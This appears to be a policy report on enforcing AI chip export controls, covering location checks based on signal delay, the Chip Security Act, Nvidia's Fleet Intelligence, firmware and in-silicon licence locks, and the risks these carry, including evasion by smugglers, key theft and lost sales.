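| Timed check | A maximum distance, typically tens to hundreds of kilometres | Works only while the chip is on and connected |
| GPS | A position within 3 to 100 metres | Cheap to fake, weak indoors |
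| Site visit | Direct sight of the machines | Labour, and time for the owner to prepare |
| Video inspection | A view of the site without travel | Staged or AI-generated pictures |
| Sworn statement | Somebody to prosecute for lying | No evidence apart from the signature |

Timed checks and site visits work well together. A timed check can cover every connected chip each day, and BIS can use the results to decide where to send its few inspectors. The inspectors can then find out whether a chip that didn't respond is broken, boxed up or missing. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) recommends using timed checks first, then visits.

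A signed challenge would also have exposed the dummy servers in the Super Micro case, because an empty casing has no key to sign with.

IAPS thought a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites a higher IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million annually. Renting existing cloud servers would be cheaper, and a demonstration on Nvidia's H100 used Google's. CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". The landmarks would cost little compared with the trade they would monitor, since even $12.5 million would buy only about 23 to 42 AI servers at the prices in the Super Micro case. However, these estimates don't include paying people to follow up the alarms.

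### The Chip Security Act

Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act on 9 May 2025, and eight House members from both parties introduced their own version on 15 May (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025). In its AI Action Plan that July, the White House also told the government to explore location verification.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed an amended version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Rehman (2026) quotes its main provisions in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. Within a year of the Act becoming law, the Commerce Secretary must require covered chips sent abroad or transferred within a foreign country to have a "chip security mechanism" that allows "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. The Secretary must also make a rule within a year requiring companies to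 tell BIS when a mechanism cannot verify this, including when there are signs of tampering. The original bill allowed 180 days for each.

The Act does not require timed checks to be the mechanism, which can be hardware, firmware, software or a physical measure such as periodic audits at the buyer's site. A certification from an American-headquartered company that keeps secure control of the chips also counts, according to *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the advocacy group CAIS Action Fund. The Commerce Department chooses among these options, so the law's effect will depend heavily on which it picks. Rehman, who says she has no legal background, makes a sound practical objection to the word "periodic": the text does not require surprise audits, and an owner who knows the date can move things before the inspectors arrive.

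CSET would at first let companies choose any method that meets its four criteria, then have BIS mandate the best ones after a trial period. CSET also wants a single body to know where each chip should be, even after several resales. Otherwise each seller would know only its own customer, and a chip could go untracked from the second sale on.

The bill limits what the government can demand. Its text, as CAIS Action Fund quotes it, does not require anything that may hinder a chip's operation, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A kill switch lets somebody disable a chip remotely, and geofencing restricts or stops it outside an approved area. The bill calls for a study of stronger measures within two years, after which the Secretary has up to two more years to require them. If the bill becomes law this month, the stronger measures could arrive as late as the end of 2030.

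### Whether the industry can do it

In March 2026 SIA, the semiconductor trade association to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that when he privately discussed the technical details with Nvidia's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said the representatives had never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm it.

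Foster's account would be weak evidence on its own, because he wants the bill to pass and is describing a private conversation. But Nvidia had already conceded most of the point publicly. AI Frontiers reported in May 2025 that the company had acknowledged it was technically feasible to develop a system that sends limited data, including a chip's location. By the end of that year, Nvidia was demonstrating one.

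SIA's word "untested" is easier to defend. The H100 demonstration showed that the exchange works, but nobody has run it on hundreds of thousands of chips in many countries, with some owners trying to cheat. In July 2025 SIA and other trade bodies asked for a full technical review before any legislation. CAIS Action Fund objects that the trade bodies also wanted proof at global scale, which only deployment can supply. A one-year deadline, with trials in the countries where diversion is most likely, would produce that evidence sooner than another study.

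The Act has not yet become law, but its chances are now good. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* on 4 December 2026 that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee and the last lawmaker whose consent was needed, had approved adding it to the final version of the annual defence bill. Congress still has to pass that bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century. The same package includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access to advanced chips.

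### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025, news reports described software that Nvidia had been showing privately. An Nvidia official said it would estimate a chip's location partly from communication delays with servers run by Nvidia, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. The main purpose of the product, now called Fleet Intelligence, is to help data centres find overheating, faulty or idle chips. Nvidia (2026) announced in May that it was generally available. The customer installs an open-source program on each server, and the program sends readings to Nvidia's cloud.

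Jacobs pointed out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that few smugglers would install such a program voluntarily. Nvidia has since moved towards requiring it. In early November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a Bloomberg report that cloud companies in the region now had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, who get preferred access to chips. On 30 November, three days before Jensen Huang's Senate hearing, Nvidia announced that it would require the software from some "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States. In BIS audits, these companies will use it to show which chips they have and where. Nvidia also said that it would check customers' sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen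 Huang faces lawmakers*.

Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre processors. Megaspeed alone had imported about 136,000 by November 2025, so coverage is still small compared with the number of chips in places where diversion is a concern. The new requirement should increase coverage, but TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* noted that Nvidia had not disclosed any penalty for customers who refuse. The obvious penalty would be to stop selling to them.

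It is also unclear how strong the evidence of location will be. Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start or how it will verify locations during audits, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). If landmarks measure how long signed answers take to arrive, the owner will find it hard to lie about location. If the software only reports the server's internet address, the owner can falsify it, because he controls the computer it runs on. TecnoAndroid adds that the software works with the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but offers attestation only on the last two. The system therefore seems to depend more on the customer's honesty for the H100 and H200, which are Hopper chips.

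Nvidia would also have a conflict of interest, because it would be checking its own customers. CSET therefore recommends that an independent organisation certified by BIS run the landmarks and the servers that collect results.

### Backdoors and the Clipper chip

China's top cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether tracking features could give the United States a way into secure systems. Nvidia denied that they could and issued a statement opposing backdoors, kill switches and spyware in chips.

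Some American critics compare location checks to the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in the 1990s. The chip scrambled private communications but let law enforcement read them using keys built into the hardware. Security experts warned that criminals could exploit the same access, and the government dropped the plan after fierce public opposition.

CAIS Action Fund answers that Clipper existed to read people's messages, whereas a timed check does not reveal what a chip is computing. The chip signs a random number, and its reply shows the landmark only which chip answered and roughly how far away it is. Clipper also used secret algorithms and needed new hardware, while a location check could use published software on existing chips. This reply is convincing on the narrow question of spying.

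The comparison is more convincing as a warning about later rules. Once a chip regularly proves its location to an outside server, a government could propose making the chip stop when the proof fails. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, who supports location checks, told Semiconductor Engineering that geofencing is "a very different thing", because whoever can switch chips off might abuse the power, or an attacker might steal it. The bill's wording on kill switches somewhat reassures foreign buyers, but a later Congress could change it.

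Customers may have more reason to worry about Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software than about a timed check alone. The software collects data on power, temperature, memory use and how busy each chip is, which can reveal something about a customer's work, such as when it is training a model. A regulator who only wants to know which country a chip is in needs none of this data. Nvidia has published the program's code, so customers can see what it collects, but this doesn't limit what Nvidia does with the data afterwards.

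### Lost sales

Chip companies fear that foreign buyers who distrust tracked chips will turn to other suppliers, such as Huawei. This concern matters little in China, where the authorities are already keeping many Nvidia chips out and Nvidia now tells investors to expect no revenue there. It matters more in countries such as Malaysia or Indonesia, but Huawei cannot yet supply many buyers abroad because it is short of memory.

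Supporters reply that location checks could increase exports. BIS imposed its new licence requirement on Malaysia and four other countries because it cannot tell which chips will be sent on to China. If buyers there could prove where their chips were, BIS would have less reason to restrict whole countries. But the Chip Security Act does not promise those buyers anything in return. If BIS added tracking and kept the licence requirement, the exporters' complaint would be fair.

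Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* questions the value of location data, arguing that knowing a chip is in Singapore would not show whether it serves an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. That is true of rented computing, but it is a poor reason to ignore smuggled hardware.

### Old chips and silent chips

Location checks would not cover most chips that smugglers have already delivered. Adding a timed check to an existing chip takes a software or firmware update, which the owner of a smuggled chip has no reason to install. The House text applies the requirement when a chip is exported or changes hands abroad, so it would not cover the 660,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates had reached China by the end of 2025.

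New chips can avoid the check by staying off the internet. A smuggled server that never contacts a landmark looks the same as one that is broken, in a warehouse, or in a secure facility with no outside connection. Avellar names shipping and storage as the main gap in timed checks. US authorities have partly filled that gap by hiding tracking devices in some risky shipments, according to a Reuters report cited in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). The Act would accept audits instead for secure facilities.

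Many chips will stop responding for legitimate reasons, such as repair. If GPUs need repair every two to five years, as Chinese repairers told Reuters, 20,000 to 50,000 of the 100,000 processors on Fleet Intelligence would need it in a typical year. BIS could not investigate each one, but it could look for patterns, such as hundreds of chips from one buyer that stop responding in the same week or never respond at all.

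A server's failure to respond would be more informative if there were a deadline. Suppose that every server had to respond from its declared country within 60 days of delivery, and that the seller could ship no more until it did. The Bangkok company in the Super Micro case could have claimed for only two months that its servers were in storage. Its purchases continued through 2024 and 2025, so halting shipments after an early missed deadline could have prevented most of the $2.5 billion in sales, though not the first shipments. Smugglers would need a new shell company for each batch, which would raise c, their cost per chip. An honest buyer whose building wasn't finished on time would also have to wait, or pay to run its servers elsewhere.

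A location check does not by itself stop anyone from using a smuggled chip. If it showed that a chip was in Shenzhen, neither BIS nor Nvidia could turn the chip off. They could cut off the buyer, prosecute anyone within reach of American courts and question later customers who resembled that buyer. All of this takes staff and political will. Foster plans to go further next year with a bill requiring advanced chips to have a licence to operate, according to Infobae.

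## Chips that need a licence to run

Offline licensing would make a chip stop working unless its owner keeps getting permission to run it. The permission is a small digital file, separate from the export licence that lets a company ship the chip.

The chip has to stop working by default, because an owner could block an "off" signal by disconnecting the chip. The chip doesn't need an internet connection, since the owner can fetch the licence file on another computer and carry it over.

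### How a licence works

CNAS and the research organisation RAND proposed the idea in January 2024. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) then described a version that a manufacturer could add through a firmware update. Each licence names one chip, has its own number, and grants an allowance of clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a processor's work. The regulator signs the licence with a secret key. The chip's firmware contains the matching public key, which can check a signature but not create one.

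When the chip starts, it checks for a licence that has a valid signature, contains the chip's own identity and has a higher number than any licence the chip has used. It records the number, adds the licence's allowance of cycles to a counter and begins work. The counter goes down with every cycle, and at zero the chip stops and checks for another licence.

Petrie's sample licence grants 10^15 cycles. At 1.7 billion cycles a second, it lasts:

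10^15 ÷ (1.7 × 10^9) ≈ 588,000 seconds, or about 6.8 days

An owner could make the licence last longer by running the chip more slowly, but the chip would do no more work in total. Petrie thought the change was probably simpler than Nvidia's mining limiter because the chip doesn't have to recognise what it is computing. He roughly estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version six.

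The design relies on four protections. Signed firmware and a block on reinstalling older versions stop the owner from removing the licence check. Protected memory stores the record of used licences so that the owner can't erase it and reuse one licence forever. Each chip's unique identity stops the owner from using one licence on thousands of chips.

Nvidia's documentation for the H100 describes the first two protections. The second requires memory that the owner cannot rewrite, so Petrie inferred that the H100 has such memory. He did not know how much of it was free, and guessed tens or hundreds of bits. If 100 bits are free and each licence uses one, licences lasting 6.8 days would use them all in less than two years. For the chip to work for five years, each licence would have to last at least 18 days, which would also let a smuggled chip run longer before it stopped.

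Petrie's alternative needs no record of old licences. The chip generates a random number each time it requests permission, and the regulator signs that number. An old signature won't work for a new number, but the owner has to contact the regulator after every restart.

Petrie acknowledges that firmware alone cannot stop physical attacks. An owner might interfere with the counter or the circuit that halts the chip.

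An essay by struct (2024) compares hardware controls of this kind to digital rights management, the locks publishers put on films and games. Chip locks have one advantage, because a smuggler has to get every chip working, while someone who breaks a film's lock once can copy the film for everybody. A firmware flaw common to all the chips would remove that advantage.

### Licences sent on to a smuggler

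Licensing alone does not reveal that a chip has moved. The Bangkok company in the Super Micro case could have requested licences for servers that had allegedly gone to China, then emailed the licence files to whoever had the servers. Petrie's design allows requests by email for chips with no internet connection.

A regulator therefore also needs location checks or inspections to know which licences to refuse. If the government had stopped renewals when prosecutors brought charges in March 2026, weekly licences would have expired within days and six-month licences by September. Smugglers could keep chips running longer by saving up unused licences. Petrie suggests that regulators issue more licences only after receiving signed proof that a chip has used its old ones.

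Licensing could also help control rented computing, because a regulator could refuse to renew the licences for the chips a Chinese customer uses. But the operator could move the customer to other chips, so the regulator might have to threaten to stop renewing licences for the whole data centre.

### Limiting how chips connect

RAND's 2024 report also proposed limiting which chips can work together. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a "fixed set". Chips would exchange data at full speed within the set, but only slowly with chips outside it. A customer could run models but not combine many sets into a large training cluster. The chips would not need regular licences or a way to recognise training.

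According to Ansari, BIS had asked for comments on limiting communication with chips outside the set to 1 gigabyte a second. At that speed, the exchange after every training step in the earlier example of a seven-billion-parameter model would take 28 seconds, instead of about 0.06 seconds over NVLink.

Newer training methods exchange results much less often. Ansari cites INTELLECT-1, a decentralised training project that exchanged results once every 38 minutes. At that interval, a 28-second exchange would add about 1% to the training time. Start-ups have used such methods to train models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents, though it is unclear whether they can keep up with the largest models.

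An evader might also need to break only a few chips, and so avoid paying c, the cost per chip, for every chip in the cluster. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a few compromised devices could pass combined results between sets. Fixed sets would also make it hard for honest operators to replace failed chips. The researchers also describe an adjustable cap, which a regulator could raise for trusted customers, but a forged instruction could raise it too.

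### Thousands of small locks

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes putting thousands of security circuits inside each chip. Each circuit controls something the chip cannot work without, such as a switch that routes data. It generates its own random number, waits for the regulator to sign it, and checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer permanently built into the silicon. The circuit's usage allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power.

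Each circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand of them would use at most 400 million of the H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5%.

An attacker would have to disable most of the circuits without damaging the parts they control. Doing this on 10,000 chips would take more than 50 million successful alterations. Petrie's main hypothetical attacker, a secret project with $1 billion, would have less than $20 for each alteration. The circuits contain no secret worth stealing, since the public key only checks signatures.

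This calculation assumes that the attacker has to defeat each circuit separately. A design mistake common to all of them would be far easier to exploit, and a disturbance in the power supply might affect many at once. Petrie proposes making the circuits check their licences at random times, adding detectors for power disturbances and mixing several designs on each chip. Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors would be barely enough once designers include such protections.

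### A guard in a sealed box

In *Interim Report*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) propose the sealed enclosure described earlier, which they call "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", or FlexHEG. Its second processor sits between the AI chip and everything outside, so it can inspect, encrypt or block data passing between them.

The rules are in the second processor's firmware, so governments could change them after the sale. For example, they could require licences only for computations above a certain size. A set number of authorised parties would have to sign each update, and the processor would stop the chip if the owner missed an update due, say, every three months. To prevent governments from imposing ever stricter rules, the designers suggest letting owners return to a permanently approved basic version of the firmware, which might only limit how many chips can work together.

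A guard in one sealed box is easier to protect than circuits spread across a chip, but a successful attack on the guard defeats the whole lock. Ansari adds that nobody has published how much the AI chip would slow down if the guard handled all its traffic.

### How close these designs are

Intel On Demand already requires customers to buy licences to unlock some processor features, as O'Gara and colleagues note. Using licences to enforce export controls is harder because the chip's owner may be willing to attack the hardware.

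Ansari's April 2026 review gives each mechanism one of four ratings. "Currently deployable" mechanisms already exist as working systems or prototypes. "Near-term" ones need engineering but no basic research. Those that "require R&D" are plausible but lack working prototypes, and "speculative" ones are only concepts.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Attestation using existing commercial hardware | Near-term |
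| Licences enforced by hardware | Requires R&D |
| Off-switches embedded in the chip | Requires R&D |
| FlexHEG | Requires R&D |
| Remote disabling of chips | Requires R&D technically, speculative politically |
| Limits on networking built into chips | Speculative |

In August 2024, Petrie and colleagues reported that work was under way on a FlexHEG demonstration built from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 a unit. They did not intend it to meet all their security requirements. According to Ansari, by April 2026 nobody had manufactured FlexHEG or the embedded off-switches, or tested them against physical attacks.

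Ansari cites CNAS's estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, which would then take another four years to spread widely. If work began in January 2027, the mechanisms would be widespread between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Ansari thinks this may be too late, because governments can impose hardware rules only while a few companies in allied countries make nearly all advanced chips. He expects that concentration to end between 2032 and 2036.

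Petrie's firmware version could arrive much sooner. In 2024 he thought it might reach both new and existing chips within a year. Later hardware could use the same licence files, so regulators could set up the approval process before the stronger locks were ready.

### Foster's plan for 2027

Representative Bill Foster plans a licensing bill for 2027 that would require each advanced chip to verify its licence before connecting, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

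In *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, a talk he gave soon after lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act, Foster described licences that last about six months. The chip would check the expiry date against a trusted timer each time it started. It would also need to check while running, or an owner could keep using it past that date by never switching it off. Six months is a long time for a stolen chip to keep working. Training Tencent's Hunyuan-Large under the supercomputer limit could take as little as four months, the Institute for Progress calculated.

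Foster also worried that Nvidia's public documents seemed to mention a debug mode that bypasses secure boot. He said exported chips must not have such a mode.

Besides curbing smuggling, he wants licence renewals to help enforce future reporting rules. An operator who stopped reporting how it used its chips would face questions when its licences expired. That will make the bill more controversial than one aimed only at diverted hardware.

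Foster's party won control of both chambers of Congress in November, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*. This should make it easier to get the bill a hearing, but President Trump could still veto it.

### Keys and outages

Anyone who stole the regulator's signing key could issue unlimited licences at almost no cost per chip. Foster proposes dividing the key among six countries so that any four could issue licences together. A thief would then need four shares, but any three countries could block all new licences by refusing to sign. Petrie also suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, which would limit the damage from a theft.

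Losing the key could be just as serious. If an attacker destroyed every copy, chips with the public key built into their silicon could never get another licence. Petrie proposes keeping encrypted backups in several places, though each backup could also be stolen.

In the firmware version, dividing the regulator's key does not protect Nvidia's own signing key. A thief who had that key could load firmware that contains no licence check.

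Licensing would also give honest customers' chips new ways to fail. Suppose locks wrongly stopped one chip in a million each day. A data centre with 100,000 chips would then have one stoppage every ten days on average. That could interrupt a training run, but operators could manage it alongside ordinary hardware failures. A fault that stopped every chip at once would be far worse.

In Petrie's firmware design, a chip that loses power also loses the rest of its current licence, so a power cut could leave it unable to run until the regulator issues a new one. Storing several licences on each chip would let it restart without waiting. For network outages, Petrie proposes licences that last several days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage as a backup. These measures would make the system safer for an allied data centre, but would also let a smuggler keep using chips for longer after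 the regulator stopped issuing licences.

Ansari regards politics as the main obstacle to remote disabling. Many countries would object to giving the United States the power to shut down their data centres, and better engineering would not change that. Sharing the key among several governments would help if buyers trusted those governments more than the United States alone.

### Losing buyers or gaining them

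Chip companies already fear that tracking will drive away foreign customers, and a chip that can stop working gives those customers a stronger reason to buy from other suppliers.

Proponents reply that a reliable lock could let the government allow sales it would otherwise ban. Petrie thinks this gives Nvidia a reason to build one. He suggests having independent researchers look for flaws and relaxing export controls if they find no serious ones. CNAS (2024) recommended that the Commerce Department define a set of security features and exempt chips that have them from new restrictions. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from rebuilding.tech, makes a similar proposal, with staged deadlines because some mechanisms need years of research.

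This reply is more convincing for Malaysia, where a lock would reduce the risk of diversion, than for China, whose government is unlikely to welcome chips with an off-switch. O'Gara and colleagues also caution that governments might need extremely high confidence in the technology before relaxing existing controls. They think it more feasible to avoid extending the controls to other countries.

### Chips already sold

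A firmware lock could in principle cover chips that customers already own. Petrie suggests that governments compel owners to install it where the law allows, or that companies make it a condition of warranty cover. Owners who refuse could also lose favourable treatment when they apply to buy more chips. None of these measures would work on the owner of a smuggled chip.

The stock of unlocked chips is also growing quickly. Petrie cites research by Luke Emberson and David Owen that found the total computing power of Nvidia chips was doubling every 10 months. Developing a hardware lock would take 18 months to four years, and at that rate the total would by then be 3.5 to 28 times its present size. If every new chip then had the lock, the same growth would reduce the unlocked chips' share of computing power to about 4% after another four years, but the smuggled ones would still work.

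If a firmware lock took one year to introduce, the stock of unlocked chips would grow to only about 2.3 times its present size. This is a good reason to start with firmware, even though a firmware lock would be easier to break than one built into the silicon.
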